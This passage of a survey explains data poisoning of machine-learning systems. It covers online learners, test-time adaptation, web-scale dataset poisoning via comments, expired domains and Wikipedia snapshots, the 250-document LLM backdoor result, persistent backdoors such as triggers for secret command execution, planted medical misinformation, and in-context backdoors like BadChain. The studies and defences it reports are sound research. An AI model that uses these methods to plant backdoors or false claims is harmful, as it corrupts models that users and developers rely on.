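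*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In the semi-online setting, the learner trains on a stream of data and only the final model matters. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, so the attacker also cares about its errors along the way. If the model is a running average, the attacker should save the poisoned data for the end of the stream in the semi-online setting, but has to keep adding it in the fully online setting. In the paper's experiments, attacks designed for streams did significantly better than an attack that ignored the order of the data.

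A follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), examined defences that restrict which examples the learner will accept. It calls a defence weak if a simple attack can reach its target model with a few poisoned examples, and strong if no number of examples is enough. For example, suppose the running average is 5 and the attacker wants to raise it to 12. If the learner accepts only values between 0 and 10, the attacker can never succeed. If it accepts any value within 2 of the current average, the attacker can send 7, then 7.2, then 7.4, and reach the target after 35 values. The second filter fails because it moves with the model it is supposed to protect. The sphere has the same flaw, and so does a network detector that cleans its own training data.

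A defender can therefore benefit from a fixed test set. Barreno and colleagues suggested testing the learner on the same known intrusions, and variants of them, after each retraining. If it suddenly misses many of them, somebody may have tampered with the training data. This test would catch a sphere that has drifted over a known intrusion, but not one that has drifted towards a new kind of intrusion.

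Retraining less often would slow such attacks, since the attacker in the sphere example gets further with the same 16 points when there are more rounds of retraining. But it would also give evaders more time to study an unchanged model. Huang and colleagues point out that retraining can defend against adversaries who learn about a detector and adapt to it, and in 2011 they considered secure retraining an open problem. Some systems now use a separate drift detector to notice when the data has changed, which gives attackers another component to target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) note that it is unclear how evasion and poisoning work when drift detectors and malware classifiers are used together.

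### Tay

The best-known story about a system corrupted in use is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability. He did not explain what the vulnerability was or how Tay learned from conversations.

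The public evidence that Tay was a case of data poisoning is incomplete, although people often cite it as one. Some of Tay's worst messages appeared because users told it to repeat what they wrote. A program can do this without learning anything, so those messages show a badly designed feature, not a causative attack. Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated, which may have come from other users or from the public data that Microsoft used to build it. Even if Tay learned from its users, Lee's account leaves open whether their messages changed a model's weights or were stored as phrases for later use.

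If Tay was an online learner, its launch was close to the worst case in Kloft and Laskov's analysis. A new chatbot has few ordinary users to outweigh a coordinated group, so the group can supply a very large share of the data. Developers who wait months before retraining a language model on its users' conversations at least have time to inspect the data.

### Models that adjust to each batch

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to the inputs it is processing, without access to the right answers. This is meant to help it handle conditions that were missing from its training data. For instance, a network trained on clear photographs might adjust to a batch of pictures taken in fog.

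Many image networks standardise their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Normally both numbers come from the training data and stay fixed. A simple way to adapt the network is to calculate them from the current batch instead, which removes some of the effect of the fog. But the network's answer for each image then depends on the other images in the batch.

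Suppose a network computes a value for each image, subtracts the batch average, and reports a stop sign if the result is positive. In a batch of ten images, the value is 6 for a stop sign and 4 for each of the other nine, so the average is 4.2 and the network recognises the sign. An attacker can make the network miss the sign, without changing its picture or the network's weights, by replacing one of the other images with one whose value is 30. The average then rises to 6.8, and the result for the stop sign falls to −0.8.

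In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu, Jia and colleagues made models misclassify other people's unaltered images by adding a small fraction of malicious images to the same batch. The attack worked against six adaptation methods. A spammer cannot make a fixed filter block a legitimate email just by changing their own messages, but test-time adaptation makes this kind of interference possible when the attacker's inputs are in the same batch as the victim's.

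One remedy is to mix the batch's average with the fixed one from training. If the training average in the example is 4, an equal mixture gives 5.4, and the network recognises the stop sign again. The mixture also makes the network slower to adjust to real fog.

Other methods update some of the network's weights after each batch, so a malicious input can affect people whose images arrive later. Cong, He and colleagues attacked several such methods in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), whose title uses "poisoning" for attacks made after deployment. The Berkeley definition clearly covers these attacks, because the attacker's inputs serve as training data for the updated weights. It fits the simpler version less well, since the average lasts for only one batch and few people would call calculating it "training". Even in that version, the attacker changes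 how the model treats somebody else's input, which an ordinary evasion attack cannot do.

How dangerous these attacks are in practice depends on what the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues let the attacker see the model and the other images in the batch, but someone sending images to an online service would usually see neither. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) tested attackers without access to other users' images and found that adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested.

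## Can someone poison a language model by publishing web pages?

Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay and see its reply within seconds. Getting text into the pretraining data of a large language model is slower and less certain. Someone publishes a page, a crawler may copy it, and a developer may train a model on the copy months or years later. The publisher needs no access to the developer's systems but can't know which pages the developer will use. A page that is used for training influences what the model learns, so planting text this way is a causative attack open to anyone with a website. Researchers have mostly studied whether planted text reaches the training data separately from how it affects the model.

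### From the page to the weights

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and all of those in FineWeb, another. A page has to pass through several steps to influence a model:

1. A crawler requests the page and saves the code that the server returns.
2. A program extracts the text and discards menus and other clutter.
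3. Filters remove pages that are too short or repetitive, are in the wrong language, or look like low-quality writing.
4. Deduplication removes extra copies of the same document.
5. The developer trains the model on what remains, and each document adjusts the weights slightly.

Planted text can drop out at any of the first four steps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would be lost if an attacker owned no website and posted comments on other people's. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the altered pages through the procedure that produced Dolma 3.

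| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference, presumably because the same comment under two articles still leaves two different pages. The planted text also had little effect on filtering. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5 percent of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2 percent, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters evaluate whole pages, and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so the results probably depended mostly on the rest of each page.

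At these rates, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the final collection. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which software can do. However, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, and spam protection on real sites would probably raise the number. The estimate also covers only one procedure, and other developers filter differently.

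Advertisements are a poor way to poison a language model, even though anyone can pay to put one on thousands of pages. A page usually loads its advertisements by running scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page before any scripts run, so the text of the advertisement usually doesn't reach the archive.

### Expired domains and timed snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would gain that access, and found two weaknesses in how people distribute large datasets.

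Some datasets of captioned images contain only the images' web addresses and captions. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million captioned image addresses. Its publishers do not supply the images, partly because of cost and copyright, so users have to download them from the original websites. If one of those websites' domain names expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

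They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. To test what such an attack could do, they altered their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches images with text. The simulated attacker could change images but not captions. When they replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, the model gave six of ten chosen images the wrong label they intended.

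The second weakness affects text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a crawler is unlikely to collect a malicious edit. But language model developers typically use the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, and the process that makes these copies reached each article at a predictable time. An edit made shortly before that time would stay in the copy even if an editor then undid it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia this way. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

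Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the original images. A downloaded image that differs from the original in any way produces a different code, so the user can discard it. The group also added this check, as an option, to the program most people use for downloading. The group notified Wikipedia too, and suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for editors to review recent changes before releasing a copy.

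One of the paper's conference reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw, because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes after they first made their findings public. They looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none.

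### 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison needed to compromise a language model as a percentage of its training data. That is reassuring for developers of large models, since even a small percentage of trillions of tokens is a huge amount of text for one attacker to place.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested the assumption behind this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100,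 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when it is given a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test the backdoor, the group had the model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

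The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The models acquired the backdoor at about the same point in their training, when they had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The table compares this with an attack that needs a constant share of the training data. The last column shows how many poisoned documents the larger models would have required if that share had stayed the same as for the smallest model.

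| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If an outsider needs to plant only a fixed number of documents, larger training sets make the attack easier, because they take in more of the web and so offer more places to put the same 250 documents. Larger sets would make the attack harder if the outsider had to supply a fixed share of the data.

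The spam filter with the invented words gives a rough idea of why clean data might not dilute a backdoor. If a word occurs only in the attacker's messages, and the operator has filed those as legitimate, its raw spam score is 0 no matter how many other messages the filter has learned from. A trigger phrase that nobody else uses is similar to those invented words. Another possible factor, suggested by Souly and colleagues, is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the poison's smaller share.

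They also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training, and continued training it on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than their share of the text did.

The experiments leave three important gaps. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the biggest commercial models are much larger and learn from far more text. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch languages. Finally, writing gibberish or German is simple behaviour, which may take fewer examples to teach than anything an attacker would profit from.

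### Does the poison survive later training?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already looked at the second gap. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data in two stages, as a developer would. They tried four attacks:

- a trigger that makes the model write gibberish
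- a trigger that makes it repeat the text it was given, which might include a company's private instructions
- a trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests
- a bias towards one product over another, or towards a factual error, with no trigger at all

Every attack except the one with harmful requests still had a measurable effect at the end. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 percent of prompts, and without the trigger the model's answers looked no different from a clean model's. Models with the harmful-request trigger were no less safe than clean ones, though their answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present. Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought their models might have been too weak to learn something so complicated.

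The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. That is a million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. A few hundred or a few thousand documents could therefore probably produce a simple backdoor like this that lasts into the finished assistant, at least in models of this size.

The command-running backdoors of Hu and colleagues are a harder test because the behaviour is more useful to an attacker and the clean training afterwards was longer. The clean training had three stages, the last of which rewarded the model for completing tasks on a computer. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was already 92.0 percent after the first stage and barely changed after that. The clean training made the backdoor usable rather than removing it, because the first stage taught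 the model the format in which users would give it tasks.

That result came from poison written like technical notes, which state the rule as a fact. When the documents imitated conversations, as those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues did, the attack succeeded in only 3.2 percent of tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response, but does not remove a false claim if nothing else the model has learned contradicts it.

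Larger models were also more vulnerable. The technical notes succeeded in 13.1 percent of tasks on the model with 600 million weights, 51.9 percent on the one with 1.7 billion, and more than 90 percent on the one with 4 billion. All three models learned from the same amount of text, though, so this doesn't show that a fixed number of documents would keep working as the training data grows.

Just 250 documents would not have been enough either. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents for their other trigger, the row of punctuation marks, from about 500,000 to 2,500, the success rate fell from 20 to 1.4 percent. They did only one training run at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the attack clearly became much weaker.

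Two other papers support this, although both poisoned fine-tuning data instead of web text. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor made a model secretly use one of its software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor worked with fewer than 750. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers made of several strings that all had to be present. When a trigger had ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 poisoned examples. The near-constant number of examples needed therefore seems to differ between backdoors, and 250 is the number for an easy one.

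### Planted claims

A backdoor needs a trigger, but an attacker may not want one if the aim is for the model to repeat a lie to everybody who asks. The planted pages then have to compete with whatever else the training data contains on the subject, like the harmless messages about watches in the spam example.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues managed this with comparisons. One of their finished models generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, along with invented areas for both. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested more dangerous claims in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation about vaccines, and harmful content in the model's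 output increased by 4.8 percent. The tokens came from 2,000 articles that the team generated with a language model for five dollars. The poisoned models still passed standard tests of medical ability, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes the team's estimate that attacking a larger model, with 70 billion weights and two trillion tokens of training data, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much data, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied to false claims, the original 2,000 articles might be enough. But twenty times as much data would normally contain about twenty times as much accurate writing about vaccines,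 which contradicts the planted articles, so the assumption of a constant share is probably closer to the truth here than for backdoors. An attacker would have an easier time with a subject that hardly anyone else has written about.

Later training may also weaken planted opinions. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company to its rival, such as Citroën to Renault, by adding short questions and answers to the training data, of the kind that could appear in a comment section. When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In their smallest model, with 65 million weights, about 40 percent of the effect remained.

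So in these experiments the surviving effect became smaller as models grew, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues became stronger. The studies differ in the behaviour they planted, the wording of the poison and the training that followed, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. It does mean that nobody can yet predict how a much larger commercial model would respond to the same pages. (When a chatbot repeats the claims of a propaganda network or a protest group, it may also have found them through a web search, without having learned them at all.)

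### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data to defend their own work. Nightshade is a program that lets artists make hard-to-see changes to their pictures before publishing them. If a developer trains an image generator on enough of these pictures without permission, the generator starts to respond wrongly to certain words in users' requests. The "unlearnable examples" described earlier are meant only to make pictures useless for training, but Nightshade is meant to damage the model. In Berkeley terms this is a causative attack, since the definition depends on what the attacker influences, not on whether the attack is justified.

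*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on Nightshade, a program that alters images to disrupt models trained on them. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produces for a given word. People downloaded the program 250,000 times within five days of its release. Later studies found that protective alterations weaken when model developers adapt their training or enlarge the images before using them. The downloads are evidence that many artists wanted the protection, but not that any company's model was harmed.

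Other tools produce text and code. A "tarpit" such as Nepenthes answers crawlers with an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The service Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb. Deliberately corrupted text has therefore reached a real training collection, which Carlini and colleagues could not show in 2023. However, these few hundred documents of varied nonsense are unlikely to have much effect because, unlike the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, they don't all teach a model the same thing.

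Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran Poison Fountain's code through a public procedure for selecting training code. Invented facts, misused functions or broken logic appeared in 66.5 percent of the samples, but 93.6 percent of all the samples passed, close to the 95.0 percent for real code. Only 16.4 percent of the tarpit pages initially passed a filter for web text, but 91.9 percent passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. These filters check whether a document looks like good writing or code, and cannot check whether it is correct.

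### What developers can do about it

If a dataset's publisher recorded the correct hash for every image, a user who checks the hashes will notice if anyone swaps an image later. But many harmless changes also alter the hash, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still there, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a cautious user would have had to discard the other 1.8 million. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because many of their users would rather have more data. Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already malicious when the crawler first saved it.

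A delay can help where someone is checking the content. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors would undo 90 percent of malicious Wikipedia edits in time if a copy were finalised after a day, compared with 50 percent after five minutes. Common Crawl has no editors, and there is no trusted version of the web to compare a new page with.

Developers could instead pay more attention to provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the articles above them, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find text that somebody added later. Each of these measures would make comment poisoning harder but would also remove honest writing. That loss matters most for languages with little text online, which are also the languages where an attacker can most easily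 supply a large share of the text. The measures would do little to stop an attacker who runs a respectable-looking website.

Filtering is difficult because an attacker may need so few documents. If 250 are enough, a filter that catches 90 percent of the poison forces the attacker to place 2,500 instead, which is more work but still possible. Developers can filter strictly, since losing some clean pages matters little when there are billions more, but the poison must still differ from clean text in a way the filter can detect. Gibberish is fairly easy to spot, unlike a false statement in good English or a dull note about a software update. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

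Developers could at least measure how exposed they are. Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own training data in known amounts and check how many remain in the finished model. This would show how much poison a real training process tolerates, at sizes outside researchers can't afford to test.

Hu and colleagues assume that some poison will get through and recommend watching what the finished model does. Whatever the trigger, the model eventually has to issue the attacker's command, and other software can block that command or ask a person to approve it. Oermann's team checks a model's medical statements against a database of known relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. Both methods defend against a training-time attack at test time, and neither requires finding the poisoned pages.

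## Is a poisoned prompt a form of poisoned training data?

Poisoned web pages take effect only after a developer trains a model on them. A language model can also pick up a task from its context, without any training. Suppose a small company with no spam filter gives a language model five old emails, each followed by the word "spam" or "legitimate", and then a new, unlabeled email. The model will usually continue the pattern and label the new email. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the labeled examples demonstrations. The model's weights do not change, so the five emails do not affect how it handles the next request.

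An attacker who gets a wrong label onto one of the five emails in the prompt corrupts the model's only examples of what the company regards as spam. That sounds like poisoning, but the attack comes long after training and leaves the model itself unchanged, so it seems more like evasion. Whether it is a causative attack in the Berkeley sense seems to depend on whether the model learns from the emails or only processes them as input.

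### Gradient descent inside the context

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which measures the errors that the current weights produce on the training examples, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle do the same calculation without changing any weights.

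The simplest case is a model with a single weight, w, which predicts y by multiplying the input x by w. With N training examples, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w by

−(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. If w starts at 0, it becomes (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ, and the trained model's prediction for a new input x is

x · (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the context. It calculates a key and a value for each example and a query for the new input. It multiplies the query by each key to decide how much each example counts, then adds up the values in those proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the layer's weights so that, slightly simplified, the key is xᵢ, the value is yᵢ and the query is x. After scaling by η/N, the layer's output is

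(η/N) Σ (x·xᵢ)·yᵢ

which is the same number as the trained model's prediction.

Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1), which all follow the rule y = x, and η/N is 1/6. For a new input of 1, the layer adds 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1, divides the total of 6 by 6, and correctly predicts 1. If an attacker changes the middle label from 2 to −2, the total becomes 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 and the prediction becomes −1/3. A model trained on these altered pairs by one step of gradient descent from 0 would have a weight of −1/3 and give the same answer. The prediction for a new input of 3 also changes, from 3 to −1, although the attacker didn't alter that input.

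Von Oswald and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so they also checked whether ordinary training would produce similar ones. They trained a single attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, most with ten examples each, and compared its predictions on 10,000 new problems with those of one well-tuned step of gradient descent. The predictions were almost identical, and after a simple rescaling the trained weights matched the hand-chosen ones. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, but an improved version of gradient descent described their behaviour well.

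On this account, a transformer learns on two time scales. Training slowly sets the weights, which then carry out a faster learning procedure whenever the model reads a context. An attacker could corrupt the data that either process learns from. But most of these experiments used a simplified form of attention, and the match was worse with the standard form. Von Oswald and colleagues also acknowledged that they had studied only small transformers and simple regression problems.

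### Writing the context as a change of weights

A more general result comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. It relies on the fact that an attention layer passes its output to an ordinary network layer, which multiplies it by weights. Suppose the attention layer outputs 2 when it sees only the new input and 3 when it also sees the examples, and the next layer multiplies by 4. With the examples, the result is 12. Without them, the result would also be 12 if the weight were 6 instead of 4. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. For layers with many weights, the smallest change that does this is

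ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where W is the original set of weights, a is the attention layer's output without the examples, and δ is the difference the examples make to it.

Dherin and colleagues tested an extended version of this formula on a ten-layer transformer. The original network with the examples and the altered network without them differed by about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of openly available language models.

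The result is exact, but it doesn't prove that the model has trained on the examples. Dherin and colleagues describe the weight update as a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". The update also depends on the new input. If another input led the attention layer to output 5 without the examples and 6 with them, the weight would have to rise from 4 to 4.8, not to 6. A model trained on the examples would use the same weights for every input. Dherin and colleagues found one fixed weight change that approximated the examples' effect on many inputs, but they tested this only in a small transformer that solved regression problems.

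The formula also works for any text, including text without examples, and for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of updates with the form of gradient descent, but they note that this form follows algebraically from adding updates together. The same algebra would presumably turn the innocent words at the start of a spammer's advertisement into a change of weights. If that were enough to make those words training data, a good-word attack would count as poisoning, and the distinction between poisoning and evasion would disappear.

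Their stronger evidence is a comparison with real fine-tuning. They gave a transformer a growing number of regression examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. Both procedures reduced its errors in similar ways, and the calculated updates pointed in much the same direction as the real ones.

### Do real language models work this way?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that a transformer's ability to perform gradient descent does not show that real language models do so. Most of the supporting experiments trained transformers specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product.

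They also doubted that the constructed weights could occur in a real model. More than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of the weight matrices would have to be zero, while LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, has far fewer values near zero. The construction also works only for a fixed number of examples, so adding a correct one can make the answer worse. In the case above, a layer that always divides by 6 would predict 7/6 instead of 1 if the context contained a fourth correct pair, (1, 1).

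Another test is whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, as does the sum in the worked example. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning on the same articles. Even fine-tuning methods that process the examples in sequence depended less on the order than in-context learning did.

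Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. When two prompts contained the same examples in different orders, their token lists matched each other more closely than either matched the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. On the news articles, accuracy was 42 percent after fine-tuning on 8 examples and 69 percent after 512. They considered the latter result comparable to in-context learning with a few examples.

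Dai and colleagues had reported that, in a language model with 1.3 billion weights, examples in the context and fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's internal values in similar ways. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison on untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, and found about the same similarity. On one set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and an untrained one 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match.

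They also pointed out that when a model reads examples, each layer receives information only from the layers before it, whereas gradient descent adjusts each layer using information from later layers too. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

These results are good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning, but they do not rule out that language models learn from examples in some other way. Sensitivity to order, for instance, excludes only procedures that ignore order. The online learners discussed earlier are sensitive to order, because they give recent data more weight than old data, and they still learn. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis" and conceded that a more limited version might be true. The theory has not advanced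 much since. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) still describes the existing explanations as accounts of stylised models.

The main alternative explanation is Bayesian. Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model encounters many tasks during pretraining and uses the examples in its context to infer which one it now faces. This would explain why wrong labels sometimes do little harm. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama2-7B film reviews with random labels as examples, and its accuracy on new reviews fell only from 88.6 to 82.1 percent. The model could presumably already tell a good review from a bad one and needed the examples only to identify the task. But the labels mattered much more when the task was to recognise emotions in Twitter messages, where random labels reduced accuracy from 73.1 to 43.6 percent.

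An attack is possible under both explanations. Corrupted examples can cause a model to learn the wrong rule or to use the wrong one of its existing skills. Experiments are needed to determine how well this works.

### Altered examples

He et al. assumed that a user keeps a pool of labeled examples and draws five at random for each prompt. The attacker can alter some of the pool but does not see the user's questions, the wording of the prompt or the model. Such an attacker is in a similar position to someone who poisons a training set.

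Their attack leaves every label correct and changes at most five words or characters of each text, or adds up to five tokens at the end. The attacker chooses the changes by running an open language model on an example and looking for the alteration that most disturbs the model's internal values across all its layers. The table shows the resulting percentage accuracy on film reviews.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama2-7B | GPT-4 |
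|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Random labels | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 18.5 | 81.5 |
| Some characters replaced | 26.8 | 86.1 |
| Tokens added at the end | 20.4 | 82.3 |

Guessing would get half the reviews right, so the altered examples did more than deprive Llama2-7B of useful information. The attack was weaker on OpenAI's GPT-4, for which He and colleagues had to prepare the examples using Llama2-7B. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points across all the tasks.

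The figures in the table come from a pool in which the attacker had altered every example. When the attacker altered only 10 percent of the pool, Llama2-7B lost a little over 7 points, and at 20 percent it lost 15. If a user draws five examples at random, about 41 percent of prompts contain at least one altered example when 10 percent of the pool is altered, and about 67 percent do when 20 percent is. The loss grew with the attacker's share of the pool, much as it does when an attacker adds mislabeled examples to an ordinary training set.

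This kind of poisoning is much easier to prepare than the attacks on neural networks described earlier. The attacker can test a change almost at once, because the test takes a single pass through the context instead of a training run.

The defender benefits from this too. He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the altered examples before use, which raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 20.4 to 80.2 percent when the attacker had added tokens. When the attacker had substituted synonyms, accuracy rose only from 18.5 to 52.1 percent, presumably because synonyms slightly shift an example's meaning and a paraphrase preserves much of that shifted meaning.

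### Backdoors in the examples

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the context. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the demonstrations, along with the behaviour it should produce, and the model follows the same pattern when the trigger appears in a question. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) presents this as an alternative to fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

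Simple versions of the attack fail on problems that require reasoning. Demonstrations for such problems often include the steps that lead to the answer, and a model that works through a new problem correctly is unlikely to finish with a wrong answer. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this failure by adding a false step to the reasoning in some demonstrations. In the arithmetic tasks, this step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the model tended to add the same step.

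They tested four language models on six sets of questions about arithmetic, general knowledge and manipulating letters. The attack succeeded on average 97.0 percent of the time with GPT-4, 87.1 percent with Google's PaLM2, 85.1 percent with GPT-3.5 and 76.6 percent with Llama2. Versions without the false step never exceeded 18.3 percent. Shuffling the demonstrations did not reliably stop the attack. The attack required no access to the training data or the weights, which outsiders could not get for three of the four models.

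The attacker needs extensive access to the prompt, both to insert the demonstrations and to add the trigger to somebody else's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a dishonest company that writes prompts for customers, or an intruder who intercepts messages on their way to the model. Someone with that much control could often just change the question, or alter the answer on its way back. The high success rates show how readily these models follow a corrupted pattern, but they provide little evidence of how often an attacker could supply one.

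Backdoors in the weights can also interact with demonstrations. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, so this is an ordinary training-time attack despite the title. The attacker has to plant the backdoor without knowing how a future user will word the prompt or which demonstrations it will contain. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters to misclassify any text that contained a trigger, then tested them with four clean demonstrations in formats not used in fine-tuning.

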